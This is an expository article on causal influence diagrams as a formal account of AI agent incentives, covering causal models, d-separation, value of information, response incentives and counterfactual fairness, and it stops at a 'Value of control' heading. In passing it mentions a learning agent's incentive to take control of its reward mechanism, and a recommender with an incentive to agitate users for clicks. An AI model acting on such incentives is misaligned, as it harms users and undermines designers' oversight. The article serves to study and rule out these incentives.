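# Causal influence diagrams as a formal account of AI agent incentives

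## Causal models, decisions and influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram (CID) represents a decision problem as a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows are causal influences. Some nodes are decisions that an agent makes, and some are quantities that the agent tries to maximise. An agent here is any system that chooses its outputs to do well on an objective, such as a classifier that screens job applicants or a program that plays a video game. Since 2019, researchers, mostly at DeepMind and the University of Oxford, have used CIDs to work out from a system's objective and environment which parts of the world it will use, respond to or try to change.

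A designer who specifies an objective seldom specifies the incentives that follow from it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that plays the Atari game Pong. The score counts only points won, but the agent wins points by sending the ball where the opponent cannot reach it, so it has an incentive to do that and to learn where those places are. These incentives are harmless in Pong, but the same reasoning can reveal an incentive for a hiring classifier to use an applicant's ethnicity, or for a learning agent to take control of the mechanism that computes its reward.

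Incentives in this sense depend on both the agent's objective and its environment. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out that a pilot has an incentive to fly at a safe altitude, but that the safe altitude differs between aeroplanes and helicopters. They argue that one can predict an agent's behaviour from its objective and environment, though imperfectly, without knowing how it was built, as long as it is "smart enough" to do what serves its goal. The definitions depend on this assumption, which is a large one to make about any real system. They also draw on two older theories, one about causes and one about decisions.

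### Structural causal models and interventions

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of variables in which a function computes each variable from its direct causes and an independent noise term. The formalism is due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Written out, an SCM is a tuple $\langle \mathcal{E}, V, F, P \rangle$:

- $V$ is the set of variables that the model explains (the *endogenous* variables).
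- $\mathcal{E}$ is a set of noise variables (the *exogenous* ones), one for each member of $V$, which stand for everything the modeller left out.
- $F$ is a set of functions, one for each member of $V$.
- $P$ is a probability distribution over the noise, under which the noise variables are independent of one another.

Noise is the only source of randomness in the model. Once the noise values are fixed, applying the functions in order from causes to effects determines every other variable. The probability of an event is therefore the total probability of the noise values that lead to it. Since no variable may cause itself, even indirectly, one can draw the model as a directed acyclic graph, with an arrow from each direct cause, or *parent*, to its effect. A node's *descendants* are the variables reachable from it by following the arrows.

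Carey and colleagues give the example of a university lecturer who may put a lecture online. Whether the lecture is online ($L$) affects attendance ($A$), which affects test performance ($T$). Putting the lecture online also affects test performance directly, perhaps because students can rewatch it before the test. The graph's arrows are $L \to A$, $A \to T$ and $L \to T$.

An *intervention*, written $do(L = l)$, replaces the function for $L$ with the constant $l$ and leaves the other functions and the noise unchanged. This differs from observing that $L = l$. Suppose the lecturer tends to record lectures in weeks when many students are ill. Then a student who finds a lecture online has some evidence that illness is going round. Someone who forces the lecture online gains no such evidence, because the intervention cuts the lecture off from its usual causes. The values that attendance and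 test performance would take under the intervention are called *potential responses* and are written $A_l$ and $T_l$.

A *soft intervention* replaces the function for a variable with another function of the same inputs, rather than with a constant as an ordinary intervention does. For example, a university that fixes attendance at 100 per cent makes an ordinary intervention on $A$. If it makes attendance compulsory for in-person lectures and leaves it to the student for online ones, the intervention is soft, because attendance still varies with $L$ but by a new rule.

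*Nested counterfactuals* put one hypothetical inside another. Say the lecture is in fact not online, and the lecturer wonders how much of the effect of putting it online would come through attendance alone. The quantity to compute is $T_{A_l}$, the test performance that would result if the lecture stayed in the room but attendance were what it would have been with the lecture online. The computation has two passes. In the first, one holds the noise at some setting $\varepsilon$, sets $L$ to online and reads off attendance, $a = A_l(\varepsilon)$. In the second, one puts $L$ back as it was, sets attendance to $a$ by intervention and reads off the test result:

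$$T_{A_l}(\varepsilon) = T_a(\varepsilon), \quad \text{where } a = A_l(\varepsilon).$$

Both passes use the same noise, so the comparison is between the same students on the same day. Any difference between $T_{A_l}$ and the actual $T$ comes from the path through attendance, not the direct arrow from $L$ to $T$. Incentive analysis needs this method because it has to separate a decision's effect through one variable from its effects by other routes.

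### Reading dependence off a graph

One often knows the arrows of a causal model but not its functions. The arrows alone still show a good deal about which variables carry information about which others, and *d-separation* is the rule for working this out. The rule consists of three small patterns, and Shachter gives everyday examples of each in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*.

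A *chain* is the pattern $X \to W \to Y$. Observing $W$ blocks the chain, so $X$ provides no further information about $Y$ along this path. In a simple model of a share price, for example, yesterday's price affects today's, and today's affects tomorrow's. Yesterday's price then helps predict tomorrow's only if today's is unknown.

In a *fork*, $X \leftarrow W \to Y$, the middle variable is a common cause. Companies that bid for a contract each estimate what it is worth, so its true value is a common cause of their bids. Given that value, the bids are independent of each other, provided nobody colludes. When the value is unknown, the bids are dependent, because a rival's low bid suggests that one's own estimate was too high. The standard model of bidding, which dates from 1956, included the assumption that a bidder who knows its own bid learns nothing about the contract from its competitors'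 bids. By Shachter's account, this mistake cost oil companies many millions of dollars on leases in the Gulf of Mexico before Capen, Clapp and Campbell found it in 1971. The assumption hides what is now called the winner's curse, the tendency of the winning bid to be the one with the largest error.

A *collider*, $X \to W \leftarrow Y$, behaves the opposite way. It is blocked by default, and observing $W$ or any of its descendants opens the path. For example, a cold and a cat allergy both cause sneezing but are otherwise unrelated. If a visitor starts sneezing at a friend's house and then notices scratches on the furniture, a cold becomes less likely, because the scratches suggest a cat and a cat would explain the sneeze.

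In general, a set $Z$ of observed variables blocks a path if the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in $Z$, or a collider whose middle variable and all its descendants are outside $Z$. If $Z$ blocks every path between $X$ and $Y$, regardless of the direction of the arrows, then $Z$ *d-separates* $X$ from $Y$. Otherwise $X$ and $Y$ are *d-connected*.

If $Z$ d-separates $X$ from $Y$, they are independent given $Z$ in every model with that graph, whatever its functions and noise. If they are d-connected given $Z$, they are dependent given $Z$ in at least one such model, but not necessarily in all of them. In an example from Shachter, two spun coins determine a prize, so both coins have arrows to the prize. If both coins are fair and the player wins when they match, the chance of winning is one half whichever way the first coin lands, so the first coin alone carries no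 information about the prize despite its arrow. If the second coin is biased, the first coin and the prize are dependent.

A graph can also represent every independence correctly and still be wrong about causes. For example, suppose a mission needs a full fuel tank, and a gauge measures the fuel level. One graph has arrows from the tank to both the gauge and the mission. Another has an arrow from the gauge to the tank and one from the tank to the mission. Both graphs make the gauge and the mission independent given the tank, so passive observation can't distinguish them. But the second graph, if read causally, wrongly implies that changing the gauge reading would change the amount of fuel in the tank.

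### Influence diagrams as an aid to the person deciding

Nothing so far involves decisions. Diagrams that include them come from decision analysis, a branch of management science that helps clients with hard decisions. Ronald Howard and James Matheson, who worked in that field, invented the influence diagram. In *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (2005), they date the invention to the mid-1970s, while Horvitz's *From the Guest Editor* (2005) dates its introduction to the late 1970s. The founding manuscript circulated as a 1981 technical report and was hard to find until the journal *Decision Analysis* published it in 2005.

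Howard and Matheson intended influence diagrams for communication at least as much as for calculation. They open their original paper, *Influence Diagrams*, by complaining that mathematical formalism is a poor way to communicate with most people, who have no training in it. The usual tool was the decision tree, which has a branch for every combination of choices and outcomes and soon becomes too large to fit on a page, whereas an influence diagram has one node per variable.

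An influence diagram has three kinds of node, which a vacation example can illustrate. A traveler's choice of activity is the *decision* node. The weather and the long-range forecast are *chance* nodes, because they are uncertain and she doesn't control them. Her satisfaction, which she wants to maximize, is the *utility* node. It has arrows from the weather and the activity, and the weather also has an arrow to the forecast. The arrow from the forecast to the activity is an *information link*, which means that she sees the forecast before she chooses. There is no arrow from the weather to the activity because she has to put down a deposit before she knows how the weather turns out.

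Information links, the arrows into a decision, show only what the decision maker will have observed. Shachter warns against reading them as what the decision "depends upon", since everything in the diagram bears on what would be a good choice. In an AI setting, for example, a link from an applicant's school to a hiring decision means that the classifier receives the school as an input, but may not use it.

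For years the field worked mainly on solving such diagrams, that is, finding the decision maker's best choice for each possible observation. Shachter's *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* (1986) gives an algorithm that does this for any well-formed diagram without first converting it to a decision tree. Each diagram takes one decision maker's point of view and treats other people's relevant choices as uncertain events. In Shachter's example of a medical screening test, the treatment is a decision node in the patient's diagram but a chance node in the nearly identical diagram of the clinic offering the test, because the clinic does not control what the patient will do.

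The arrows between chance nodes were not usually causal either. They stood for probabilistic relevance, which is enough for picking the best option. Heckerman and Shachter, in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995), therefore judged the ordinary influence diagram an inadequate representation of causal dependence. One remedy was Howard canonical form, a stricter format in which everything a decision affects must be a deterministic function of its parents, with the uncertainty moved into separate nodes that the decision cannot affect. For example, an oil prospector's drilling cost is uncertain and also depends on whether she drills. Canonical form splits it into an uncertain "cost if drill", fixed by geology and the market, and an actual cost determined by that node and her decision.

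That is already close to an SCM, at least downstream of the decision. In 2002 the statistician Philip Dawid completed the move to an SCM with what he called a functional influence diagram, in which every node except the decisions has a function and a noise term. But Dawid (2014) prefers a decision-theoretic approach to causality that needs neither potential responses nor deterministic functions, and considers it more straightforward both philosophically and mathematically.

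### Predicting an optimiser that someone else designed

The researchers who brought these tools into AI safety kept the mathematics but changed who uses it. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) write, "we invert the perspective". The decision node now belongs to a machine learning system, and the person reading the diagram is its designer, an auditor or a worried outsider. Like Shachter's clinic, she faces a choice that she does not make. The clinic assigns a probability to what the patient will do, whereas she keeps the system's choice in the diagram as a decision and predicts it by assuming that the system will do whatever scores best. A footnote in the 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues compares this to Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, the practice of predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as having goals.

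A causal influence diagram is a directed acyclic graph whose nodes are decisions, utilities or ordinary variables (called *structure nodes* in the 2021 paper). Utility nodes have no children. Every arrow between non-decision nodes, and every arrow out of a decision, represents a causal influence. This requirement is stronger than earlier writers' requirements, and the incentive definitions depend on it. The parents of a decision are its *observations*.

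The 2019 paper's running example is a system that recommends a daily calorie intake, with the user's fitness as its utility. Fitness depends on the calories and on how physically active the user is. The system cannot measure activity directly and relies on the step count from a fitness tracker, so activity has an arrow to the step count, and the step count has an information link to the recommendation. A single-step reinforcement learning problem has a similar diagram. In *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, it has four nodes: a first state, an action the agent chooses after seeing that state, a second state that depends on both, and a reward that depends on the second state. The designer usually knows most of these arrows without research because she chose the inputs and the objective.

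A diagram has no numbers until one adds functions and noise, as Dawid did, to make a *structural causal influence model* (SCIM, pronounced "skim"). A SCIM is a tuple $\langle \mathcal{G}, \mathcal{E}, F, P \rangle$, where $\mathcal{G}$ is a CID whose variables each have finitely many possible values, $\mathcal{E}$ is a set of independent noise variables, one per node, $P$ is their distribution and $F$ contains a function for every node *except the decisions*. Utility nodes take real values so that they can be added. Carey and colleagues introduced the SCIM in 2020, and the 2021 paper, which merges their work with the 2019 paper, credits Dawid with the original idea.

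The agent fills the gap in $F$ with a *policy*, written $\pi$, which is the rule by which it picks its decision from what it observes. In a SCIM with one decision $D$, a policy is a function from the observations and the decision's own noise term to the possible values of $D$. The noise term lets the agent randomise. An *optimal policy* maximises expected total utility, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}]$, where $\mathcal{U}$ is the sum of all the utility nodes. There may be several optimal policies, for example when two options are equally good, and definitions of incentives have to account for that.

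A policy has the same form as the functions in $F$, so supplying it as the decision's missing function turns the SCIM into an ordinary SCM, written $\mathcal{M}_\pi$, with the decision as one variable among the rest. All of Pearl's causal tools then apply to the agent as well as to its surroundings. One can intervene on an observation and see whether the decision changes, or override the decision with $do(D = d)$ and follow the consequences. A nested counterfactual follows them along a single path. Everitt and colleagues note that Howard canonical form allows counterfactuals only downstream of the decision, so it cannot be used to test whether an agent responds to something upstream.

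Most of the theory deals with a single agent making a single decision. This still covers supervised learning, where the decision is a prediction, and contextual bandits, where a system sees some context, picks one option and gets a reward. It also covers longer tasks if one treats the choice of a whole policy as the single decision. A multi-agent influence diagram puts several agents into one graph, each with its own decision and utility nodes. For example, the agents could be a store that sets a price and a customer who decides whether to pay it.

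### A recommender with two posts

A small recommender system will serve as the running example. It has the same graph as one in Everitt and colleagues, where a system chooses between political and apolitical posts, and its numbers are invented. The system shows a user one post, calm or heated. A calm post leaves the user settled and a heated one leaves the user agitated. The user then clicks or does not, and the system's objective is clicks. How likely a click is depends on the post and on the user's state:

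| Post | User's state | Probability of a click |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | Settled | 0.5 |
| Calm | Agitated | 0.6 |
| Heated | Settled | 0.4 |
| Heated | Agitated | 0.9 |

The diagram for this example has three nodes. The post $D$ is the decision, the user's state $O$ is an ordinary variable, and the click $U$ is the utility, worth 1 if the user clicks and 0 if not, so expected utility is the probability of a click. The arrows are $D \to O$, $D \to U$ and $O \to U$. The post therefore affects clicks both directly, because people find some posts more interesting than others, and through the user's state. The decision has no observations, so a policy here is a choice of post, or a probability of showing each.

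To make the model a SCIM, we replace the table with a function. The post determines the state, so the state's noise term has no effect. The noise term for clicks is a whole number from 1 to 10, with each equally likely. In the table's four cases, in order, the user clicks if the number is at most 5, 6, 4 and 9 respectively. Any policy for $D$ now completes the model.

Only the first and last rows of the table occur in normal operation. The post either settles or agitates the user, so a calm post never occurs with an agitated user. The middle rows describe what would happen under an intervention, and a log of past clicks would contain no examples of them. This raises the problem of *identification*, which is whether one can compute a causal quantity from the available data and graph. The middle rows are needed for nested counterfactuals. Under a policy of showing the calm post, $U_{O_{\text{heated}}}$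 is the click that would follow if the post were still calm but the user were in the state that a heated post would have produced. A heated post would have agitated the user, so the relevant row is the one with a calm post and an agitated user, where the expected value is 0.6.

The functions contain more information than the table. With the thresholds above, anyone who would click on a calm post when settled would also click on it when agitated, since a number that is at most 5 is also at most 6. Suppose instead that the agitated user clicks on the calm post when the number is 5 or more. Six numbers out of ten still lead to a click, so the probability is still 0.6, but only the number 5 leads to a click in both states, and most people who click when settled would not click when agitated. An experiment that observes each user in one state at a time could not distinguish these two models, and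 a reader who shares Dawid's preference for avoiding such functions may count that in his favour. This matters little for the recommender, because the average click rates under every intervention are the same in both models, and only claims about a particular user would differ.

Without its numbers and functions, the SCIM reduces to the CID, which has three nodes and three arrows. Very many SCIMs have this graph. In some of them the user's state makes no difference to clicks, because the arrow $O \to U$ permits an influence without guaranteeing one, like the arrow from the first coin to the prize. In such a model, the system could gain nothing by agitating anybody. We therefore can't tell from the graph alone that a system has a given incentive, only that the graph *admits* the incentive, meaning that at least one SCIM with that graph has it.

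If a diagram admits an incentive, this shows only that some model with that graph has the incentive. If it does not admit one, no choice of functions, noise or numbers will produce it, so a designer who is sure of the arrows can rule the incentive out before training anything. Much of the work in this literature consists of finding tests on the graph that identify exactly which diagrams admit an incentive. Such a test is *sound* if every graph that fails it excludes the incentive, and *complete* if every graph that passes has some model in which the incentive is present. Even a sound and complete test shows only whether an incentive is possible, not how strong it is, a limit that Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a recommender that gains one click in a thousand by agitating its users can have the same diagram as one that nearly doubles its clicks that way.

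## What an optimal decision uses and what it responds to

The recommender chooses its post without observing anything about the user, but most systems have inputs. A designer may want to know which inputs an optimal policy will use and which changes in the world will alter its decision. A variable has *value of information* if observing it before deciding would raise the best attainable expected utility. It has a *response incentive* if, under every optimal policy, some intervention on it would change the decision. The two often occur together, but a system can respond to an applicant's race even when knowing it has no benefit, and some variables that would be useful to know are ones the system cannot respond to.

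### Value of information

Ronald Howard defined value of information in 1966. To state it formally, write $\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M})$ for the highest expected utility that any policy can attain in a SCIM $\mathcal{M}$. Take a variable $X$ that is not a descendant of the decision $D$, and compare the model with an information link from $X$ to $D$ against the same model without one. $X$ has value of information if

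$$\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{X \to D}) > \mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{X \not\to D}).$$

The comparison is easy to set up because a SCIM has no function for the decision, so adding a link to the decision leaves every function unchanged and only widens the choice of policies. The link cannot come from a descendant of the decision, because that would create a cycle. The recommender, for example, cannot base its choice of a post on the user's reaction to that post.

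A single agent is never worse off for gaining an observation, because it can ignore the observation. But Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out in a blog post for the Causal Incentives Working Group that extra information can leave an agent worse off when it interacts with other agents, because an adversary who knows the agent has this information may act more cautiously.

The calorie recommender in the 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues has two inputs, the step count and a noisy estimate of walking distance that a program computes from the step count alone. Physical activity has value of information, and so does the step count, as a proxy for it. The distance estimate has none, because it can't add any information about activity to what the step count already provides.

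The paper gives two readings for an unobserved variable like this one. The agent may infer the variable from what it does observe, as the calorie system infers activity from steps. Or, if the diagram only approximates reality, the agent may find a way to observe the variable directly, like a poker player who peeks at an opponent's cards.

The graph test for value of information uses d-separation. For an observation $X$, let the set $\mathbf{Z}$ contain the decision and all the other observations, and let $\mathbf{U}^D$ contain every utility node that descends from the decision. If $\mathbf{Z}$ d-separates $X$ from all of these utilities, which one writes as

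$$X \perp \mathbf{U}^D \mid \mathbf{Z},$$

then $X$ is a *nonrequisite* observation. Otherwise it is *requisite*. Only utilities downstream of the decision count, because news about a payoff that the agent cannot affect does not help it choose. Conditioning on the other observations isolates what $X$ adds to them. To test a variable that the agent does not observe, one first draws the missing link and then applies the same condition. A diagram admits value of information for $X$ exactly when $X$ is requisite in the graph with that link.

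One can run the test by hand with a procedure from the 2019 paper. One first marks the decision and all the observations except $X$, then traces backwards against the arrows from a utility downstream of the decision. At any unmarked node, the trace may turn and go forwards. If it meets a marked node while going forwards, it must turn and go backwards. If it meets one while going backwards, it stops. $X$ is requisite if some trace reaches it. In the calorie example, when the step count is under test, the trace reaches it by going back from fitness to physical activity and then forwards. When the distance estimate is under test, the step count is marked, so the trace cannot continue through it to the estimate.

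How much an observation is worth depends on the model's numerical parameters, and *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) measures this value as a ratio. In its example, a buyer decides whether to buy a car that may be a lemon. The two good outcomes, buying a good car and declining a lemon, require different actions, and perfect information then has a value of 2, meaning that an informed buyer can do up to twice as well as an uninformed one.

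### Response incentives

Carey and colleagues introduced response incentives because a variable can have value of information without affecting an agent's behaviour. In their example, a pilot's altitude sensors are broken beyond repair. The altitude still has value of information, since the pilot would fly better knowing it, but the pilot cannot respond to it without a working sensor.

A policy $\pi$ *responds* to a variable $X$ if there is an intervention $do(X = x)$ and a setting $\varepsilon$ of the noise for which

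$$D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon),$$

so that the intervention changes the decision. $X$ has a response incentive if all optimal policies respond to it. The word "all" deals with ties. An agent that does equally well with either of two options could let the day of the week settle the matter, and nobody would call that an incentive to respond to the day of the week.

The policy stays fixed during the intervention. Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who waters his lawn according to the weather forecast. If somebody alters the forecast after he has settled on this rule, his watering changes accordingly. Under the definition, he cannot find out about the alteration and adopt a different rule.

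$X$ can have a response incentive only if it influences the decision through an observation that is worth using. The graph test for this uses the *minimal reduction* of the diagram, written $\mathcal{G}^{\min}$, which is the diagram with the information links from all nonrequisite observations removed. By the theorem in the 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues, a single-decision CID admits a response incentive on $X$ if and only if $\mathcal{G}^{\min}$ has a directed path from $X$ to $D$.

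A variable can have value of information without a response incentive. In the 2019 paper's example, exercise dirties the user's gym clothes. Knowing the state of the clothes would help the calorie system, especially if the user takes the tracker off in the gym, so it has value of information. But no arrow leads from the clothes to the recommendation, so spilling coffee on them would not change the recommendation, and there is no response incentive.

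The tracker's designer is the opposite case if the system knows the tracker's firmware. Facts about the designer then add nothing, so the designer has no value of information. But a different designer might have written different firmware, which would have led to a different recommendation. The diagram therefore admits a response incentive on the designer.

Both cases arise because information can travel either way along an arrow, but influence travels only forwards. The test for value of information therefore works on any influence diagram with the right independences, including the older kind without causal arrows, while the test for response incentives needs the arrows to be causal. Suppose an agent reads the fuel gauge from the previous section and decides whether to launch the mission. The fuel level can have a response incentive, because it moves the gauge and the gauge informs the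 launch. Reversing the arrow between the tank and the gauge leaves every probability the same under every policy, but the tank no longer has a path to the decision, so the test misses the incentive. An appendix to the 2021 paper makes this argument with an abstract pair of diagrams.

### Why the tests are sound and complete

The soundness proof uses a lemma that every single-decision SCIM has an optimal policy that uses only requisite observations. Such a policy can be constructed from any optimal policy by choosing possible values for the nonrequisite observations and acting as the original policy would if it always saw those values. d-separation makes the utilities independent of the nonrequisite observations given the decision and the requisite observations, so the new policy has the same expected utility.

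If two thermometers always agree, each is redundant given the other, but an agent that discards both loses the temperature. The graph test keeps at least one of them because it uses only the arrows, which do not reveal that the thermometers always agree. The paper proves that removing all nonrequisite observations together is safe.

Both soundness results follow. If $X$ is nonrequisite, some optimal policy ignores it, so removing its link to the decision does not lower the maximum expected utility, and $X$ has no value of information. If the minimal reduction has no directed path from $X$ to the decision, no intervention on $X$ can affect the decision of a policy that uses only requisite observations. At least one such policy is optimal, so there is no response incentive on $X$, which would require every optimal policy to respond to $X$.

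Completeness is harder to prove. If the test classifies $X$ as requisite, then $X$ and some utility are d-connected, so there is a model in which the utility depends on $X$. But that dependence may not make $X$ useful for the decision. For example, $X$ could determine whether a fair bet is for one pound or ten, which changes the spread of the winnings but leaves their expected value at zero. Or $X$ could raise the expected utility of every option by the same amount, so knowing it would not change the choice. Nielsen and Jensen assumed that dependence was enough in their 1999 attempt at a completeness proof, and Everitt and colleagues identify this as the gap in their argument. Causal-inference researchers later reached the completeness result independently.

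The proof needs a model in which the agent must use the observation, and Everitt and colleagues construct one for every graph that passes the test. In the simplest case, a hidden fair coin $S$ takes the value 1 or −1, an observation $W$ copies it, and the utility is $S \cdot D$. An agent that sees $W$ chooses $D = W$ and gets a utility of 1 every time, while one that cannot see $W$ averages 0 whatever it does, so $W$ has value of information.

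To create a response incentive on a variable $X$ upstream of $W$, the construction fixes $X = 1$ in normal operation and sets $W = X \cdot S$. The intervention $do(X = 0)$ makes $W$ equal to 0 however the coin landed. The resulting decisions score 0 on average against the original coin, whereas the normal decisions score 1. The intervention must therefore change the decision for at least one setting of the noise under every optimal policy.

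In some graphs, the only open path from $W$ to the utility runs through colliders that the agent can observe, directly or through their effects. The construction then places several coins along the path. $W$ gives the result of the first coin, the utility depends on the last, and each collider indicates only whether the coins on either side of it match. With $W$ and these reports, the agent can infer each coin in turn, including the last. Without $W$, it knows which coins match but not how any of them landed.

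### Predicting a student's grade

In the main example of the 2021 paper, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades and wants it to be accurate without treating people differently by race or gender. In the diagram, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of the student's education, and education affects the university grade. Gender affects none of these. The model's inputs are the applicant's high school and gender, its decision is the predicted grade, and its utility is accuracy, which depends on the predicted and actual grades.

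The two observations are the applicant's high school and gender. The high school is requisite because it connects to accuracy through education and the actual grade, and conditioning on the decision and gender doesn't block that path. Gender is nonrequisite. Its only arrow goes into the decision, and from there a path can continue forwards to accuracy or back to the high school. Conditioning on the decision blocks the first path, and conditioning on the high school blocks the second. The minimal reduction therefore removes the link from gender to the decision and keeps the one from the high school.

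The minimal reduction therefore contains the path race → high school → predicted grade, and the diagram admits a response incentive on race. The test for value of information adds a link from race to the decision. High school is already an input to the predictor and blocks the path from race to the grade, so race has no value of information. Gender has neither a response incentive nor value of information.

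If the university hides the high school from the predictor, race no longer has a path to the decision, so the response incentive on race disappears. But hiding the school also unblocks the path from race through school and education to the grade, so the diagram now admits value of information for race.

| Variable | Predictor sees the high school | Predictor does not see it |
|---|---|---|
| High school | Value of information and response incentive | Value of information only |
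| Race | Response incentive only | Value of information only |
| Gender | Neither | Neither |

Some invented numbers show the size of these effects. Half the applicants belong to group J and half to group K. North school takes 70 per cent of group J and 20 per cent of group K, and South school takes the rest. At North, 80 per cent of students later get high grades, against 30 per cent at South. A predictor given the school predicts high grades for North and low grades for South, and is right 74.5 per cent of the time. Adding the applicant's race does not change its accuracy. Given neither, it does best by predicting high grades for everyone, and is right 52.5 per cent of the time. Given only race, it predicts high grades for group J and low grades for group K, and is right 62.5 per cent of the time.

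The predicted grade responds to race even though the predictor never sees it. Suppose a student's school depends on their race and a noise term, which is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. A student in group J attends North if the number is at most 7, and a student in group K attends North if it is at most 2. For the half of applicants whose number is from 3 to 7, a different race would change both their school and their predicted grade.

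Everitt and colleagues recommend hiding the high school, since this removes the response incentive. In their diagram it also removes all useful information, because the only remaining input is gender, and the predictor can do no better than treat all applicants alike. A real system would have other inputs, and because race has value of information, an optimal predictor could use an input that correlates with race as a substitute for it. Everitt, Fox and colleagues say it is still an open question exactly when a system has an incentive to use one variable as a proxy for another.

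### Counterfactual fairness

The response incentive on race corresponds to an established definition of unfairness. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction about a person fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different demographic group. In the notation of influence diagrams, a policy $\pi$ is *counterfactually fair* with respect to a sensitive attribute $A$ if

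$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(D_{a'} = d \mid \mathbf{pa}^D, a) = \Pr\nolimits_\pi(D = d \mid \mathbf{pa}^D, a)$$

for every decision $d$, every alternative value $a'$, and every combination of observations $\mathbf{pa}^D$ and attribute $a$ that can occur. To compute the left-hand side, one takes what is known about an applicant and updates the probabilities of the noise values. One then sets the attribute to $a'$ and recalculates everything downstream, including the inputs that the predictor would have seen.

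Everitt and colleagues prove that, in every single-decision SCIM, there is a response incentive on $A$ exactly when no optimal policy is counterfactually fair with respect to $A$. If there is no response incentive, some optimal policy never responds to $A$, and such a policy is fair. Conversely, suppose some optimal policy is fair. It may choose at random among several decisions, but fairness means that changing $A$ cannot change which decisions it might choose. A new policy that always takes the first of these decisions, in some fixed order, is still optimal and does not respond to $A$, so there is no response incentive.

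Kusner and colleagues show that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it is a function only of variables that do not descend from the sensitive attribute. A decision can therefore be unfair only if the attribute is its ancestor. This ancestor test detects whether some policy could be unfair, while the response incentive test detects whether every optimal policy might have to be. In the grade example, race and gender are both ancestors of the predicted grade, so the ancestor test flags both, but the response incentive test flags only race.

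A particular trained predictor can be unfair to women even when there is no response incentive on gender, because it may be suboptimal or may use gender to break ties between equally good predictions. The ancestor test therefore gives more assurance to someone auditing a finished model. Response incentives are more useful to someone still choosing the inputs and the objective, because they show whether good performance and fairness can conflict.

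A predictor can sometimes be made fair by adding an input rather than hiding one. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, an insurer predicts accident rates from the colour of a customer's car. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of a certain race also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. If the insurer uses only colour, it charges them more. If all the relationships are linear, adding race as an input solves the problem, because the regression subtracts the part of the colour preference that is due to race and keeps the part that reflects aggressive driving. The direct effect of race on the prediction then exactly cancels its effect through colour. The diagram with both inputs still admits a response incentive on race, because the effects would not cancel with other functions, so showing that this predictor is fair requires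 the functions as well as the arrows.

Those functions include claims that cannot be checked against any data. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024) stresses that counterfactual fairness, which he helped define, depends on such claims. *Demographic parity* requires only that decisions have the same distribution in every group, which one can verify from records. Silva shows that a predictor can satisfy demographic parity and still be counterfactually unfair.

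In a variant of the grade model, North takes half of each group. In one version, students attend North if their noise number is at most 5, whatever their race, so race makes no difference to anybody. In another, this rule holds for group J, but members of group K attend North if their number is 6 or more. Changing any student's race would then move that student to the other school and reverse the prediction. Both versions satisfy demographic parity and would produce identical data, even if an experiment could assign race at random. Claiming that a model has a response incentive on race can therefore require an untestable assumption, whereas ruling one out from the graph does not.

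A response incentive also does not show how much unfairness the predictor adds to what already exists. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (2022) proposes to measure this by comparing the disparity in a model's predictions with the disparity in its training labels. In the original grade model, 65 per cent of group J and 40 per cent of group K get high grades, a gap of 25 points. The optimal predictor forecasts high grades for 70 per cent of group J and 20 per cent of group K, which doubles the gap to 50 points.

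The paper also finds that the loss function affects when a system has an incentive to do this, and this holds for the same numbers. If the university let the predictor state a probability and scored it by squared error, the predictor would state 0.8 for North and 0.3 for South. The group averages would be 0.65 and 0.40, the same as in the actual grades. Race has a response incentive under both scoring rules.

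### Two universities with the same data

One objection to counterfactual fairness is that it rules out every causal path from the sensitive attribute to the decision, including paths that many people would accept. The best-known example is admissions at Berkeley, which Bickel and colleagues analysed in 1975. The university admitted a larger share of male applicants than of female applicants, but women had applied to more competitive departments. Pearl argued that the university was not discriminating against women, because gender affected admission only through the choice of department.

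Everitt and colleagues (2019) observe that this argument assumes something about the university's purpose. They imagine two universities that both admit students likely to perform well and both use the applicant's choice of department. One uses that choice to fit the right number of students into each department. The other wants fewer women and uses it as a covert proxy for gender. The causal path from gender through department to admission is the same at both.

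Value of information distinguishes these universities, but response incentives do not, because both diagrams admit a response incentive on gender. The university that is filling places gains nothing from knowing an applicant's gender once it knows the department. The university that wants fewer women would still benefit from knowing it, because gender is part of its objective. The 2019 paper therefore proposes value of information as a sign of disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a sensitive attribute. This is an alternative to labelling each causal path as fair or unfair by hand.

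Carey and colleagues suggest that an attribute should raise concern only if it has both value of information and a response incentive. They apply this test to a car accident predictor whose inputs are a customer's address and marital status. Age affects accidents but not the inputs, so it has only value of information. Race affects the address, which affects how many accidents get recorded, so race has only a response incentive. Marital status has neither, so none of these attributes raises concern under the test.

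The grade predictor would also pass, with or without the high school, because race never has the two properties together. Under the combined test, a predictor may therefore use a variable that race has shaped, as long as race itself would add nothing further. Someone who thinks the differences between the high schools result from discrimination has no reason to accept this.

Any such test requires knowing what the decision-maker is trying to achieve. An outsider sees both universities using the same kind of data and may be unable to tell which objective each is pursuing. Everitt and colleagues concede this and compare it to the difficulty of deciding which causal paths to label unfair. They expect the problem to be smaller for machine learning, where the designer chose the objective. A rejected applicant, or a regulator without access to the training objective, would still face it.

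## What an agent has reason to control

Value of information and response incentives concern what influences a decision. Designers also care about the decision's effects, such as whether a recommender has a reason to agitate its users, or a forecasting system a reason to make its forecasts come true. A variable has *value of control* if the agent could attain a higher expected utility by choosing how the variable depends on its causes, whether or not the agent has that power. It has an *instrumental control incentive* if the decision's effect on utility through that variable matters under every optimal policy, so this concept involves only influence that the decision already has.

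### Value of control

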